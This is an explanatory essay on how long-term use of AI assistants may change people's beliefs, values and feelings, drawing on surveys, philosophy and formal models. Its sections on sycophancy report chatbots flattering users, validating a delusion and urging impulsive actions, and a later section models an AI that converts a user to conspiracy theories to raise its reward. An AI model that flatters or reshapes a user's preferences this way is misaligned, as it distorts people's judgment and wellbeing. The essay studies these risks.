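# Preserving people's ability to evaluate AI's influence on their thinking and feelings over time

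## What it means to judge an AI's influence on yourself

People who talk regularly with an artificial intelligence (AI) system may come to think, feel and seek help differently over the months. Preserving their ability to evaluate that influence means keeping them able to notice a change, decide whether they want it, and go back if they do not. This is difficult because they assess the change with their own judgement, which may also have changed. Research on the subject covers general-purpose assistants and companion apps. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are chatbots built for many tasks. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are built for friendship, romance or emotional support.

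Suppose a woman in a strained marriage tells a general-purpose AI assistant about her day most nights for a year. A friend then asks whether using it has been good for her. She says it has, because she sleeps better, quarrels less and feels understood. She may be right, but she is treating four questions as one, and they can have different answers.

Marriages and moods change over a year anyway, so to judge whether an AI assistant changed her, a person would have to compare her year with the one she would have had without it. Nobody can observe that other year. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead.

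Judging an AI's influence on yourself includes noticing how you have changed. A woman who talks to an AI about her husband may notice that she feels calmer, but may not notice that she now describes him in phrases from the AI's replies, or that she hasn't called her sister since the spring. People can also overestimate an AI's influence by crediting it with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

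*Does she endorse the change?* Suppose she has become less willing to let things go. She might be glad of it, having put up with too much for years. But a year of sympathetic replies from the AI may have helped produce that approval, in which case it is unclear how strongly her approval supports the view that the change was good.

A person judging an AI's influence on her can ask whether she could undo it. She can delete an app in a minute, but getting back into the habit of talking things over with her husband takes longer, and if she has left him, she may not be able to. Whether she can undo a change is a separate question from whether she likes it.

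### What gives an assistant lasting influence

Most friends would tire of hearing about the same marriage every night, but an AI assistant is available at any hour, even for the fortieth account of the same quarrel. One respondent quoted in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, valued the feeling that "there's always somebody there that wants to talk".

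When an AI remembers past sessions, a user's complaint about a husband in March can shape a reply in October, and the husband never gets to correct the record. Memory can also worsen sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when the user is wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that this happened in some cases, though the company had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly.

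Personalisation tailors the tone and content of replies to one person. *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, from the think tank CFG, argues that it works through ordinary habits of mind. People more readily accept what matches their existing beliefs, and a reply tailored to someone's profile will often match those beliefs. Users also do some of the tailoring themselves, and 28% of the Elon respondents had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them.

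People have relied on technology before, and drivers who follow satellite navigation can lose some of their skill at finding the way. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) expect larger risks from chatbots because these combine memory and personalisation with a manner so human that people respond to them socially. This argument, based on how chatbots work, gives good reason to expect their influence to build up, but no estimate of how much.

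### How ratings of single replies become training

Training determines which replies the woman is likely to get on any of those nights. Developers commonly train models with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

1. A person reads a prompt and two possible replies, and picks the better one.
2. From many such choices, engineers train a second model, the reward model, to give any reply a score *r*. They fit the scores so that the chance of reply A beating reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means A wins about 73% of the time.
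3. The assistant generates replies to new prompts and the reward model scores them.
4. The training program adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat many times.

The formula does not account for a reply's later effects. Suppose a woman writes that her husband forgot their anniversary. One reply sympathises and agrees that he does not care. The other sympathises and asks whether he knew that the day mattered to her. A rater with half a minute to spare may well pick the first, and will never learn if it makes the couple's next quarrel worse. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) criticises the whole method because the comparisons are quick and local, while the consequences come after someone has acted on the reply.

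A company could wait and collect the later outcome. According to *Position* (2026), this seldom happens because companies rarely measure long-run outcomes and because such outcomes are hard to turn into a dense training signal, meaning frequent feedback on particular replies. At ten replies a night, the woman receives 3,650 in a year. Even with a perfect measure of how her marriage fared, an engineer could not tell which replies had helped. Companies also have a commercial incentive not to wait, since they can see at once whether users are satisfied and keep coming back.

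On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, by its own account, had been trained with a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users had liked the new version in a small test, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's early assessment was that the clicks and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because the changes came together, the episode does not show how much the clicks contributed, but it does show that users' immediate approval failed as a safety test in this case.

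Companies train their models on more than approval. OpenAI also rewards correctness, safety and conformity with its written rules for model behaviour. Using an automatic classifier, Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of conversations seeking relationship guidance, compared with 9% of all guidance conversations. A common form was agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Anthropic's engineers then wrote artificial relationship dilemmas and had a separate copy of Claude grade the replies against the company's written principles. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor on relationship guidance, though other changes to the model may have contributed. Such a grader can mark down flattery that a user would have enjoyed, but the written standard is a proxy for the long-term outcome, which nobody in the process has observed. Researchers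 have used trials lasting weeks and conversation records to study how far approval and long-term benefit diverge.

### Four kinds of long-term effect

Mitchell and colleagues define longitudinal effects as those that grow stronger, or appear at all, only as the interaction goes on. They sort these effects into four categories.

*Socio-affective* effects concern attachment and social habits. One example is emotional dependence, in which a person relies on an AI for comfort so much that they are distressed without it or neglect other sources of support. The woman who no longer rings her sister may be becoming dependent, though no one could tell from a single night's conversation.

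*Cognitive* effects concern skill and reasoning. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues on students solving mathematics problems. The students did better with GPT-4, then did worse than a control group when they worked alone, a loss that stays hidden while the tool is available.

*Epistemic* effects concern beliefs, opinions and goals. CFG describes a 2026 case report of a woman with no psychiatric history who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot's replies had repeatedly validated this belief as it formed. One case cannot establish what caused the belief, but it illustrates how agreement might gradually entrench one.

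*Clinical* effects are mental-health problems and compulsive use. Mitchell and colleagues describe a hypothetical user who mentions signs of mental distress ten times. If this happens within one conversation, it may be curiosity, but the same words spread across ten weekly sessions may point to a serious and lasting problem. A model that cannot distinguish these cases may respond wrongly to both.

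The categories overlap, since the belief about the dead brother is both clinical and epistemic. The taxonomy lists only risks, drawn from existing literature, and doesn't estimate how often each occurs. Benefits can build up just as slowly. If the woman gradually became more confident about raising hard subjects with her husband, a single session would not reveal that either.

### How many people use AI for emotional support

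Estimates of how many adults use chatbots for emotional support or companionship range from 4% to a third, largely because surveys ask different questions. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. About half used chatbots, roughly a quarter used them daily, and one in ten used them for emotional support or advice. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 42% used them to search for information. Among adults under 30, one in five got emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

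The Elon survey, from May 2026, has a higher headline figure, counting 27% of US adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". That group includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement in the past six months, which was the most common qualifying use. Only 32% of the group (roughly 9% of internet-using adults) had discussed feelings or things on their minds, and 38% (roughly 10%) had sought advice on personal matters. Both of these shares of internet-using adults are close to Pew's figure.

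The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a survey of 2,028 people, of whom 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% did so daily. RAND, a US research institute, found that the share of adolescents and young adults who asked chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from about 13% in early 2025 to 19% that November, according to AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots For Mental Health*.

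Most emotional use of AI happens on general-purpose assistants. In the full tables of *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), 54% of the Elon group used ChatGPT most and 27% Gemini, while 1% named Character.AI. General-purpose assistants accounted for nearly six in ten emotional uses in the British survey, according to eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy*. Companion apps still have many users. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) puts English-language apps at 16 million daily and 68 million monthly users worldwide. But people who choose an app for romance or friendship may differ from people who gradually start confiding in a work tool, so findings about one group may not apply to the other.

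The woman with the strained marriage is therefore not an unusual user. In the Elon group, 29% had talked to an AI about problems in their personal relationships. Nearly half had been using AI for one to two years and another 17% for three years or more, although that question covered all kinds of AI use.

### How researchers measure a change

Comparing people who confide in an AI with people who do not is weak evidence of the AI's effects, because unhappy people may be more likely to start confiding in one. Researchers can remove this problem by randomly assigning who uses the assistant, or who gets which version. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. A later difference between them then comes from the assistant or from luck, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference luck would produce.

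Trials have limitations. Mitchell and colleagues note that participants drop out, that people may behave differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations, and that trials typically last only weeks. A trial also estimates an average effect. If an assistant helps half its users and harms the other half equally, the average is zero, and users can't tell from the result which half they are in.

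Researchers often express a difference as an effect size so that they can compare results measured on different scales. They divide the gap between the group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and two groups average 50 and 48, the effect size is 0.2. Researchers write this as *d*, or as *beta* when it comes from a regression, a statistical model that relates an outcome to one or more possible causes. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.2, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. A small effect can still matter if it reaches millions of people or keeps growing.

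Most outcomes in this field come from people's own reports of their loneliness, mood or reliance on the AI. Self-report is often the best source available for feelings, but it has a particular weakness as a measure of influence, because the judgement people use to answer may itself have shifted. An independent check uses evidence that does not depend on their present judgement, such as a diary from before the first conversation or a test taken without the AI's help. In the Elon survey, 20% of respondents had tried a different kind of check, using an AI to assess whether their use of AI was healthy or dependent.

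## Why a person changed by an influence may be a poor judge of it

The woman with the strained marriage says that a year of nightly conversations has been good for her. Her friend has good reason to believe her, since nobody knows her life better than she does. But the friend also has a reason to doubt her claim, even without thinking her dishonest or foolish.

1. To judge whether an influence was good, a person needs standards, such as a view of what a good marriage or a good listener is like.
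2. A long influence can change those standards.
3. If it changes them in its own favour, the person will tend to approve of it whether it was good or bad.
4. Her later approval is therefore not independent evidence that the influence was good.

Such approval can still be some evidence that the assistant helped. Suppose, using invented figures, that the friend starts out thinking help and harm equally likely. If 90% of the people an assistant helps approve of it, but only 20% of those it harms do, then hearing approval should raise the friend's confidence that it helped from 50% to 82%. If harm usually alters people's standards too, so that 80% of harmed users approve, hearing approval should raise that confidence only to 53%. A complaint would then be more informative, because it would make harm twice as likely as help.

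### Testing the premises

The first premise is hard to deny. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, argues that people who suspend all their convictions in order to be neutral cannot work out what to care about, because they have to start from something they already care about. But the premise applies much more to endorsing a change than to noticing one, since some of what the woman wants to know is plain fact. Her phone's call log shows whether she rang her sister in June, and a change in her values doesn't alter that.

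Standards do change. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, observes that values sometimes shift so gradually that people notice only when an event or conflict makes them look. Psychologists call a version of this problem response-shift bias. If the woman honestly rates her husband's listening at six out of ten in January and three in December, he may be listening less, or she may have come to expect more.

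But standards rarely change all at once. A woman who sees her husband differently may still have her old view of fairness, and can use it to ask whether she has been fair to him. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, describes self-reflection as piecemeal, with people examining one trait at a time and never their whole selves from outside. She would have no independent standard to judge by only if the assistant had influenced every standard she has, which a year of talk about one marriage is unlikely to do.

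Premise 3 is the most open to doubt because it concerns the direction of the change. A good mathematics teacher, for example, leaves students better able to spot the teacher's own mistakes. The argument requires a person's standards to shift in favour of the influence, and sycophancy is one way this could happen. Someone whose assistant agrees with her every night may come to think that being understood means being agreed with, and by that standard the assistant will do better than her sister. This mechanism is plausible, and researchers have modelled it numerically, but it needs evidence from real users.

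A similar problem arises when developers check whether an AI has understood someone correctly. In Kim's *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* (2026), a system infers from a person's language that they are anxious and changes its questions and advice accordingly. Later the person reports anxiety. The system may have detected the anxiety, caused it, taught the person to call an old feeling anxiety, or changed which behaviour was recorded. A new questionnaire would not show which explanation is right, because someone who has spent weeks interpreting themselves with the AI's help will use those interpretations to answer it. Kim would keep such reports as evidence but compare them with assessments that the AI's inference had not influenced.

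### Whose desire is it?

Philosophers disagree about whether autonomy, the ability to act on values that are one's own, depends on how a person came to have their desires. Frankfurt thinks it does not. His 1971 paper on freedom of the will, reprinted in Watson's collection *Free Will* (1982), distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order volitions, which involve wanting a particular desire to move one to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wants a different desire to move him. A willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. His will is not free, since the craving would move him even if he didn't want it to, but Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely because he is moved by the desire he wants to be moved by. Frankfurt adds in a footnote that this addict may be fully responsible for taking the drug even if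 somebody else deliberately made him addicted.

In Frankfurt's later lectures, too, what counts is a person's present effort to manage themselves, "not the story of how we came to be" in our situation. If the woman wants her nightly conversation, is glad to want it and feels no inner conflict, he thinks she has all the freedom a finite creature can reasonably hope for. She need not be enthusiastic, since weary resignation also counts as accepting a desire.

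Watson objects that the citizens of *Brave New World* might pass this test. In Aldous Huxley's novel, the state conditions people to love their assigned places. On Watson's view, Frankfurt's distinctions explain what is wrong with compulsion but not what is wrong with indoctrination. Frankfurt can answer that causes outside our control shape all of us, and that they could produce a harmonious will as easily as anything else could. Even if that answer succeeds, the friend can't use it to judge whether the year did the woman good. Frankfurt calls the unity of such a will purely structural, which means she could have it whether or not what she wants is worthwhile, and even while suffering terribly.

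Christman gives history a larger place. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out the three conditions Christman proposed in 1991. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended;
- nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance;
- her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

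The later chapter tests for alienation instead of resistance. A person is alienated from a trait if she feels constricted by it and wants to reject it. Christman imagines a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, which she had suppressed from memory. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, she was not autonomous in it. Someone who thinks her parents were too strict but accepts how she turned out passes the test, because the test concerns her attitude to the trait, not to its cause.

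On this account, whether the contented user's new view of her husband is autonomously hers depends on what she would think if she learned how it arose. She might learn that users' approval had helped to train the assistant, and that in a year it rarely asked how her husband saw things. If she would then want to be rid of the view, it was not autonomously hers, even while she was content with it. If she would not mind, it probably was. Christman adds that the reflection must not itself be distorted, for instance by drugs, intimidation or an education that severely limited her chances to raise questions. A year of one-sided sympathy is milder than any of these, but if it has made her less willing to consider her husband's side, her not minding is weak evidence that the view is her own.

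Reflection can also do harm. A person who tells her partner that she has been reassessing their relationship can shake it, even if she has decided to stay. Christman concedes this, and also that people see only part of what motivates them. A user who reviewed her attachments every week might damage some worth keeping and still miss the influence she was looking for.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), the political theorist Jon Elster calls preferences that people adjust to what is possible for them adaptive preferences. The title comes from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Such preferences are a problem for any theory that measures welfare by satisfied wants, because it implies that a fox who no longer wants the grapes loses nothing by being kept from them. According to the preface to the 2016 edition, Elster holds that the fox would still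 have been better off with the grapes. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that people make this adjustment without being aware of it, to escape the discomfort of wanting something they cannot reach.

Suppose the woman gave up hope that her husband would ever listen, and now says she never much cared to talk to him. Her contentment with the assistant then looks like sour grapes, and the friend should discount it. But if her husband was always willing to listen and she came to like the assistant better, Elster's diagnosis does not fit, because it covers only people who settle for an AI when they think they can't have what they wanted.

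The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), considers experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Becoming a parent is the standard example. People cannot know beforehand what it will be like for them, and afterwards they judge it with preferences that it gave them. On this view, the woman's contentment may be real, but neither it nor her earlier doubts can show which of her two judgments is wrong. Her case differs from parenthood in that she made several hundred separate choices to have a conversation and never faced a single large one.

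### Should an AI advisor follow the present self or the earlier one?

The same disagreement becomes a design problem, which Lang calls the Anchoring Problem, when an AI advises people according to their own values. The AI can keep adjusting to whatever its user now values or aspires to, or it can preserve the values the user started with.

Lang imagines an advisor that builds two models, one of the user as they are and one of the person they hope to become, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap. A lapsed vegetarian, staying with a generous host, asks whether to eat the meat on offer. The advisor reminds the user of their hope to give up meat, and the user replies that this is not who they are. There are three possible explanations:

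- The advisor's models were wrong from the start.
- The models were right, but the user's values have really changed.
- The models are still right, but the user is denying a value they hold, through weakness of will or lack of self-knowledge.

If a user says "I never believed that", this suggests the first explanation, while "I no longer believe that" suggests the second. The third is hard to detect because the user may say either. An advisor will therefore endorse excuses if it always defers to the user, but it will hold people to values they have outgrown if it never does.

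Lang borrows a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard between a dominant outlook, which a person endorses on reflection, and a subordinate one, which still influences them. An advisor should normally support the dominant outlook, but the subordinate one is sometimes the start of a better view. For example, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape slavery while believing it is wrong to help him, and an advisor loyal to Huck's considered values would have told him to turn Jim in.

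Lang proposes co-reasoning, in which user and advisor owe each other reasons. The advisor points out inconsistencies and asks what changed, without vetoing anything, and it asks for more justification when a change is abrupt, large and poorly explained. This would help the woman if she announced one night that she was leaving. It is less suited to slow influence, since a view of her husband that hardens slightly each week might never trigger a challenge. The advisor would have to compare her view in October with her view in January, as well as with her view in September. Even then, an advisor with the standing to say that its user is deceiving herself would have a good deal of influence, which somebody would also need to check. The proposal is philosophical, and Lang does not test it on users.

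### Beliefs and values that shift unnoticed

A person may also fail to see that there is anything to assess. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) starts with cognitive offloading, which means using something outside one's head to save mental effort, such as letting a computer store passwords. In belief offloading, people hand over the work of forming, keeping or revising a belief. The paper gives three conditions for belief offloading.

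- *Uptake*: the person adopts the belief partly because of how the AI framed, combined or recommended it.
- *Formation*: the person reasons from the belief or acts on it, which strengthens it.
- *Integration*: the belief persists and goes on guiding thought and action in other situations.

Suppose the assistant suggests that the woman's husband goes quiet to punish her. She finds this convincing, begins to answer his silences with accusations, and by autumn sees his forgotten errands as punishment too. Beliefs are connected, so a change in a central one can spread to others. The first condition concerns what caused the belief, so it can hold even if she feels that she made up her own mind. That feeling therefore doesn't show whether offloading has occurred.

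The concept's boundaries are unclear. Guingrich and colleagues say that an event counts only if it meets all three conditions, but later allow that the first two may be enough. The process can be ordinary. In one of their examples, a newcomer to Cambridge shops at an upmarket grocer on an AI's suggestion and gradually comes to identify with its customers. They distinguish this process from human testimony because an AI generates and frames a claim instead of passing on a belief held elsewhere. But a friend who proposes a theory about someone's marriage also generates and frames a claim, so people can influence each other in the way the conditions describe.

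Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, ask why people do not notice such changes as they happen. They focus on autonomy within a domain, such as medical diagnosis. A person can lose autonomy in one domain while keeping it in others. Autonomy within a domain requires both competence and values that are the person's own.

Competence depends partly on knowing when to stop trusting a tool. A cracked shovel looks and feels wrong, and a radiologist who sees that a patient has not held their breath will pause the scan. AI systems usually give no such signs of failure, and a wrong answer can look just like a right one. Users carry on when they should be checking, and their sense of how well they are doing becomes unreliable. Over time they may also lose the skill needed to check. Advice about a marriage is especially hard to check, because a misreading of the husband produces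 no visible error, and the quarrel that follows may seem to confirm the misreading.

Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change of values is authentic only if the person can become aware of it, since otherwise they cannot ask whether it fits their deepest commitments. The paper cites experiments in which people adopted an AI's slant, mostly without noticing that it had one. These experiments were short, so the claim that such shifts accumulate over long use is an extrapolation. If they do accumulate, the damage would be hard to undo. People can often recover a skill by working without the AI, but someone whose values have changed may not see the change as a problem. Researchers who study conversation records look for a related condition, situational disempowerment, which includes value judgements that are not authentically the user's.

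Not every loss matters. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer who can no longer write code alone may be better off if working with an AI lets them produce better code. Similarly, the woman could lose some skill at calming herself down without much harm. Losing the ability to tell whether her account of her husband is fair would be more serious.

### Friends, books and schools also change people

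Nearly everything in the argument from altered standards also applies to human influences. A school changes what its pupils count as a good argument, and a friend of twenty years has probably shaped the woman's idea of what friendship is. If altered standards disqualified a judge, no graduate could assess her own education. The woman can't avoid the problem by returning to her earlier standards, because other influences shaped those too. A year ago she may have put up with contempt because she had grown up expecting it, and a good friend would have tried to change that. Lang notes that law and custom treat changes of value as genuine whenever they let people revise a will, divorce or withdraw consent.

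This objection defeats any claim that a changed person must be wrong, or that an earlier self should overrule a later one. But a changed person's approval is still weak evidence that the influence was good. Former pupils' gratitude is weak evidence that a school teaches well, so parents also look at exam results and at how pupils from other schools fared. People should apply the same caution when judging an AI assistant's influence. Whether an assistant calls for more caution than a school or a friend depends on how it differs from them.

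One proposed difference is openness to reasons. Good teachers offer reasons that students can examine, and change their own minds when a student has a better one. Assistants also offer reasons, often more patiently than people do. But a sycophantic assistant gives in to displeasure as readily as to an argument, so the woman can't tell from its agreement whether her argument was any good. Human flatterers have the same defect, and developers can reduce it in a model, as Anthropic did with relationship advice. An assistant with little sycophancy might respond to reasons better than a sister who has long disliked the woman's husband. Openness to reasons separates good influences from bad ones, but not all assistants are bad influences by this standard.

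The presence of rival voices matters more. A pupil has several teachers, and a woman's sister, colleagues and favourite novelists will disagree about marriage, so each gives her a reason to question the others. An assistant can add to these voices or crowd them out, depending on how she lives. Her friend can investigate this without relying on her approval, by asking whom else she has talked to since the spring. AI influence also differs in scale. A million friends would be biased in different ways, but Guingrich and colleagues point out that most users talk to a handful of models, so one update could move the beliefs of a great many people in the same direction.

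Under Christman's test, we can also ask whether the person would accept the process if she saw all of it. The woman would rethink a year of her friend's advice if she learned that a divorce lawyer had been paying the friend to sympathise, but probably not if she learned that the friend had softened some remarks out of affection. An assistant falls somewhere between these cases, since its developer wants it to be useful and also profits when she comes back. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to accept that arrangement.

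The test is hard to apply to an AI. Nobody can show the woman the whole process, because even developers cannot fully explain why a model gives a particular reply. She would also be answering after a year of conversations that may have changed her judgment. She could partly address this second problem by writing down in January which kinds of influence she would object to, then reading the note in December. The note would have no authority to overrule her, but it would give her an earlier opinion, not shaped by those conversations, to weigh against her current one.

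## Models of how an AI's influence builds up and becomes hard to reverse

The argument from altered standards assumes that an influence can reinforce itself. Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen even to someone who reasons carefully.

### Five agreeing replies

The woman with the strained marriage wonders whether her husband goes quiet to punish her. At first she thinks this claim is 50% likely to be true. On five nights she asks her assistant about it, leaning slightly towards the claim, and each time the assistant agrees. She treats every reply as 70% reliable, meaning she expects a yes 70% of the time if the claim is true and 30% if it is false.

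Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, multiplies her odds by 70/30, or 7/3, for each yes.

- Odds after five replies: (7/3)^5 ≈ 69 to 1
- Belief: 69/70 ≈ 98.6%

But this assistant only echoes her leaning. It would have agreed with her whether or not the claim was true, so its replies were not evidence and she should still be at 50%. If she had leaned the other way, the same five nights would have lowered her confidence in the claim to 1.4%. Her arithmetic is correct, and her only mistake is assuming that the assistant's replies were 70% reliable.

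She then audits the assistant by checking how often it has been right. It said yes five times, and she is now 98.6% sure that yes is the correct answer, so it looks almost always right, well above the 70% accuracy she had assumed. If she raises her trust to match, one more yes makes her 99.98% sure. The audit fails because she is judging the assistant by a belief that came from the assistant.

An independent check breaks the circle. She can open two new conversations with memory switched off and ask the same question in each, expressing opposite leanings. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) proposes a similar test. If its answers varied independently, an assistant that was 70% reliable and ignored her leaning would agree with her both times in 21% of pairs (0.7 × 0.3). It would do so on five questions in a row about once in 2,450 attempts, while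 an assistant that simply echoed her would do so every time.

Once she knows that the assistant echoes her, she can discard all five replies and go back to 50%. Hearing a contrary opinion helps much less. If her sister, whom she also trusts at 70%, disagrees about the husband, her belief falls only from 98.6% to 96.7%, because her sister's opinion cancels only one of the five replies.

### When the evidence follows the user's own guess

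Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, put this problem in a general form. A user sees some data, d₀, and picks a hypothesis, h\*, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. She tells the chatbot her guess. An unbiased chatbot would answer with an example drawn from how the world really works, but a sycophantic one draws an example, d₁, from what she would expect to see if her guess were true. She does not know this and updates as usual. Averaged over everyone who began with the same data, the result is:

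E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The average belief is the same after the conversation as before it, so the group has learned nothing. But each person grows more confident, usually in whatever they happened to guess. If users start at even odds between two hypotheses and continue the conversation, about half end up certain of the true one and half of the false one.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had three rounds to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. In each round they stated a guess and rated their confidence, and GPT-5.1 then gave them a new sequence. Among people who received random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used the default chatbot. On a 100-point scale, confidence rose by 5 points in the default group and fell by 57 in the random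 group. The random sequences therefore helped some people find the rule and many others realise that they had not found it.

The comparison between these two groups was exploratory, and people in the random group were the most likely to leave without giving a final rating. A five-minute puzzle also doesn't involve any of the convictions people bring to a marriage.

### Can a careful user protect herself?

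In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated conversations to see how often a perfectly rational user becomes sure of something false. Each conversation concerned one yes-or-no question and lasted 100 rounds.

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each side with the probability she currently gives it.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
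3. With probability π, the chatbot makes whichever claim would most strengthen the opinion she just stated, whether or not it is true. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

A user who does not suspect sycophancy treats every reply as an honest fact, so each one multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. Starting from even odds, she passes 99% confidence when the replies on one side outnumber those on the other by twelve. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of π, the rate of sycophantic replies. With no sycophancy, users almost never became 99% sure of the falsehood. This happened significantly more often at π = 0.1, and in half of conversations at π = 1, when every reply was sycophantic.

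Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced these spirals but did not end them, since a chatbot can mislead by choosing which truths to mention. Telling the user about sycophancy helped more. An informed user knows how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, and she estimates how often it does so (π) as she goes along. She spiralled much less often, though still more than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher levels, the flattery was so obvious that she stopped believing it. Some risk remained when both remedies were combined, and the truthful chatbot misled informed users more often than the one that could invent facts. The researchers suspect that selective truth is harder to detect.

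If the informed user starts at even odds and her beliefs about the chatbot are correct, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. Most of the danger in this model therefore comes from being wrong about the chatbot. Real users know far less about a chatbot's strategy than she does, so a warning may protect them less.

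### When the AI also learns from its users

Developers use people's conversations and ratings to train later models, so users' beliefs can come back to them as the AI's opinion. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models one AI and N − 1 users trying to estimate the same unknown number. At each step, every user takes a noisy measurement. The AI pools the users' opinions, giving each a weight λ₁, and every user combines the AI's summary with their own measurements, giving the summary a weight λ₂. Users treat the summary as independent evidence although it already contains their views, so they count those views twice. The AI then learns from their updated opinions.

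If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone's estimate converges on the truth; if it is greater than 1, then with probability 1 nobody's does. With 100 users, weights λ₁ and λ₂ slightly above 0.1 are enough to cross this threshold. Above it, users' new measurements can't correct their estimates, because each measurement adds a fixed amount of confidence while the feedback loop multiplies the confidence already there.

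The theorem doesn't establish how far from the truth the group settles, so the error could be small. The model also omits fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users. Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence of the loop in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. The range of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downward after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed the same way, but only two were statistically significant. A narrower range of concepts also doesn't show that users' beliefs are false.

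### When the AI can change what its user wants

The models above concern matters of fact. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the analysis to values. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that acts step by step to collect reward. In their version, the person is in some cognitive state θ at each step, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and this state determines the reward function R by which the person scores the AI's action. The action *a* can change both the state of the world, *s*, and θ. A natural goal for the AI is to please the person at every moment:

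maximise the expected sum over steps t of R\_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

In the paper's main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob scores this at −100 at first, but at +100 once he has been converted. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him, because one loss of 100 followed by two gains of 100 is a net gain of 100. Nobody has instructed the AI to persuade him, and Bob ends up satisfied.

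Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals, which differ mainly in whose judgement the AI serves.

| Judgement the AI serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections stop counting |
| The person's at the start | The AI holds people to values they might have outgrown |
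| That of the person they would have become without the AI | The AI cannot help them do better than that |
| The person's at each moment, provided the AI does not alter how they develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's at this moment, with no planning ahead | Quick influences such as clickbait still pay |
| One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
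| That of every version of the person, all of whom must accept the result as no worse than inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

All eight either allow unwanted influence or can make the AI too cautious to be useful. The mathematics also can't show which changes are bad, because the same numbers could describe the AI introducing Bob to conspiracy theories or educating him about opera.

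### Cognitive-behavioural drift

*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) describes how user and system adapt to each other. A user's beliefs shape her questions, and the assistant fits its answers to those questions and its memory of her. Because the answers are fluent and agreeable, she grows more confident, checks less and asks narrower questions, and the assistant adapts to those in turn. The paper defines drift as a gradual, often unnoticed move away from a baseline, towards a state the person would not typically have reached alone.

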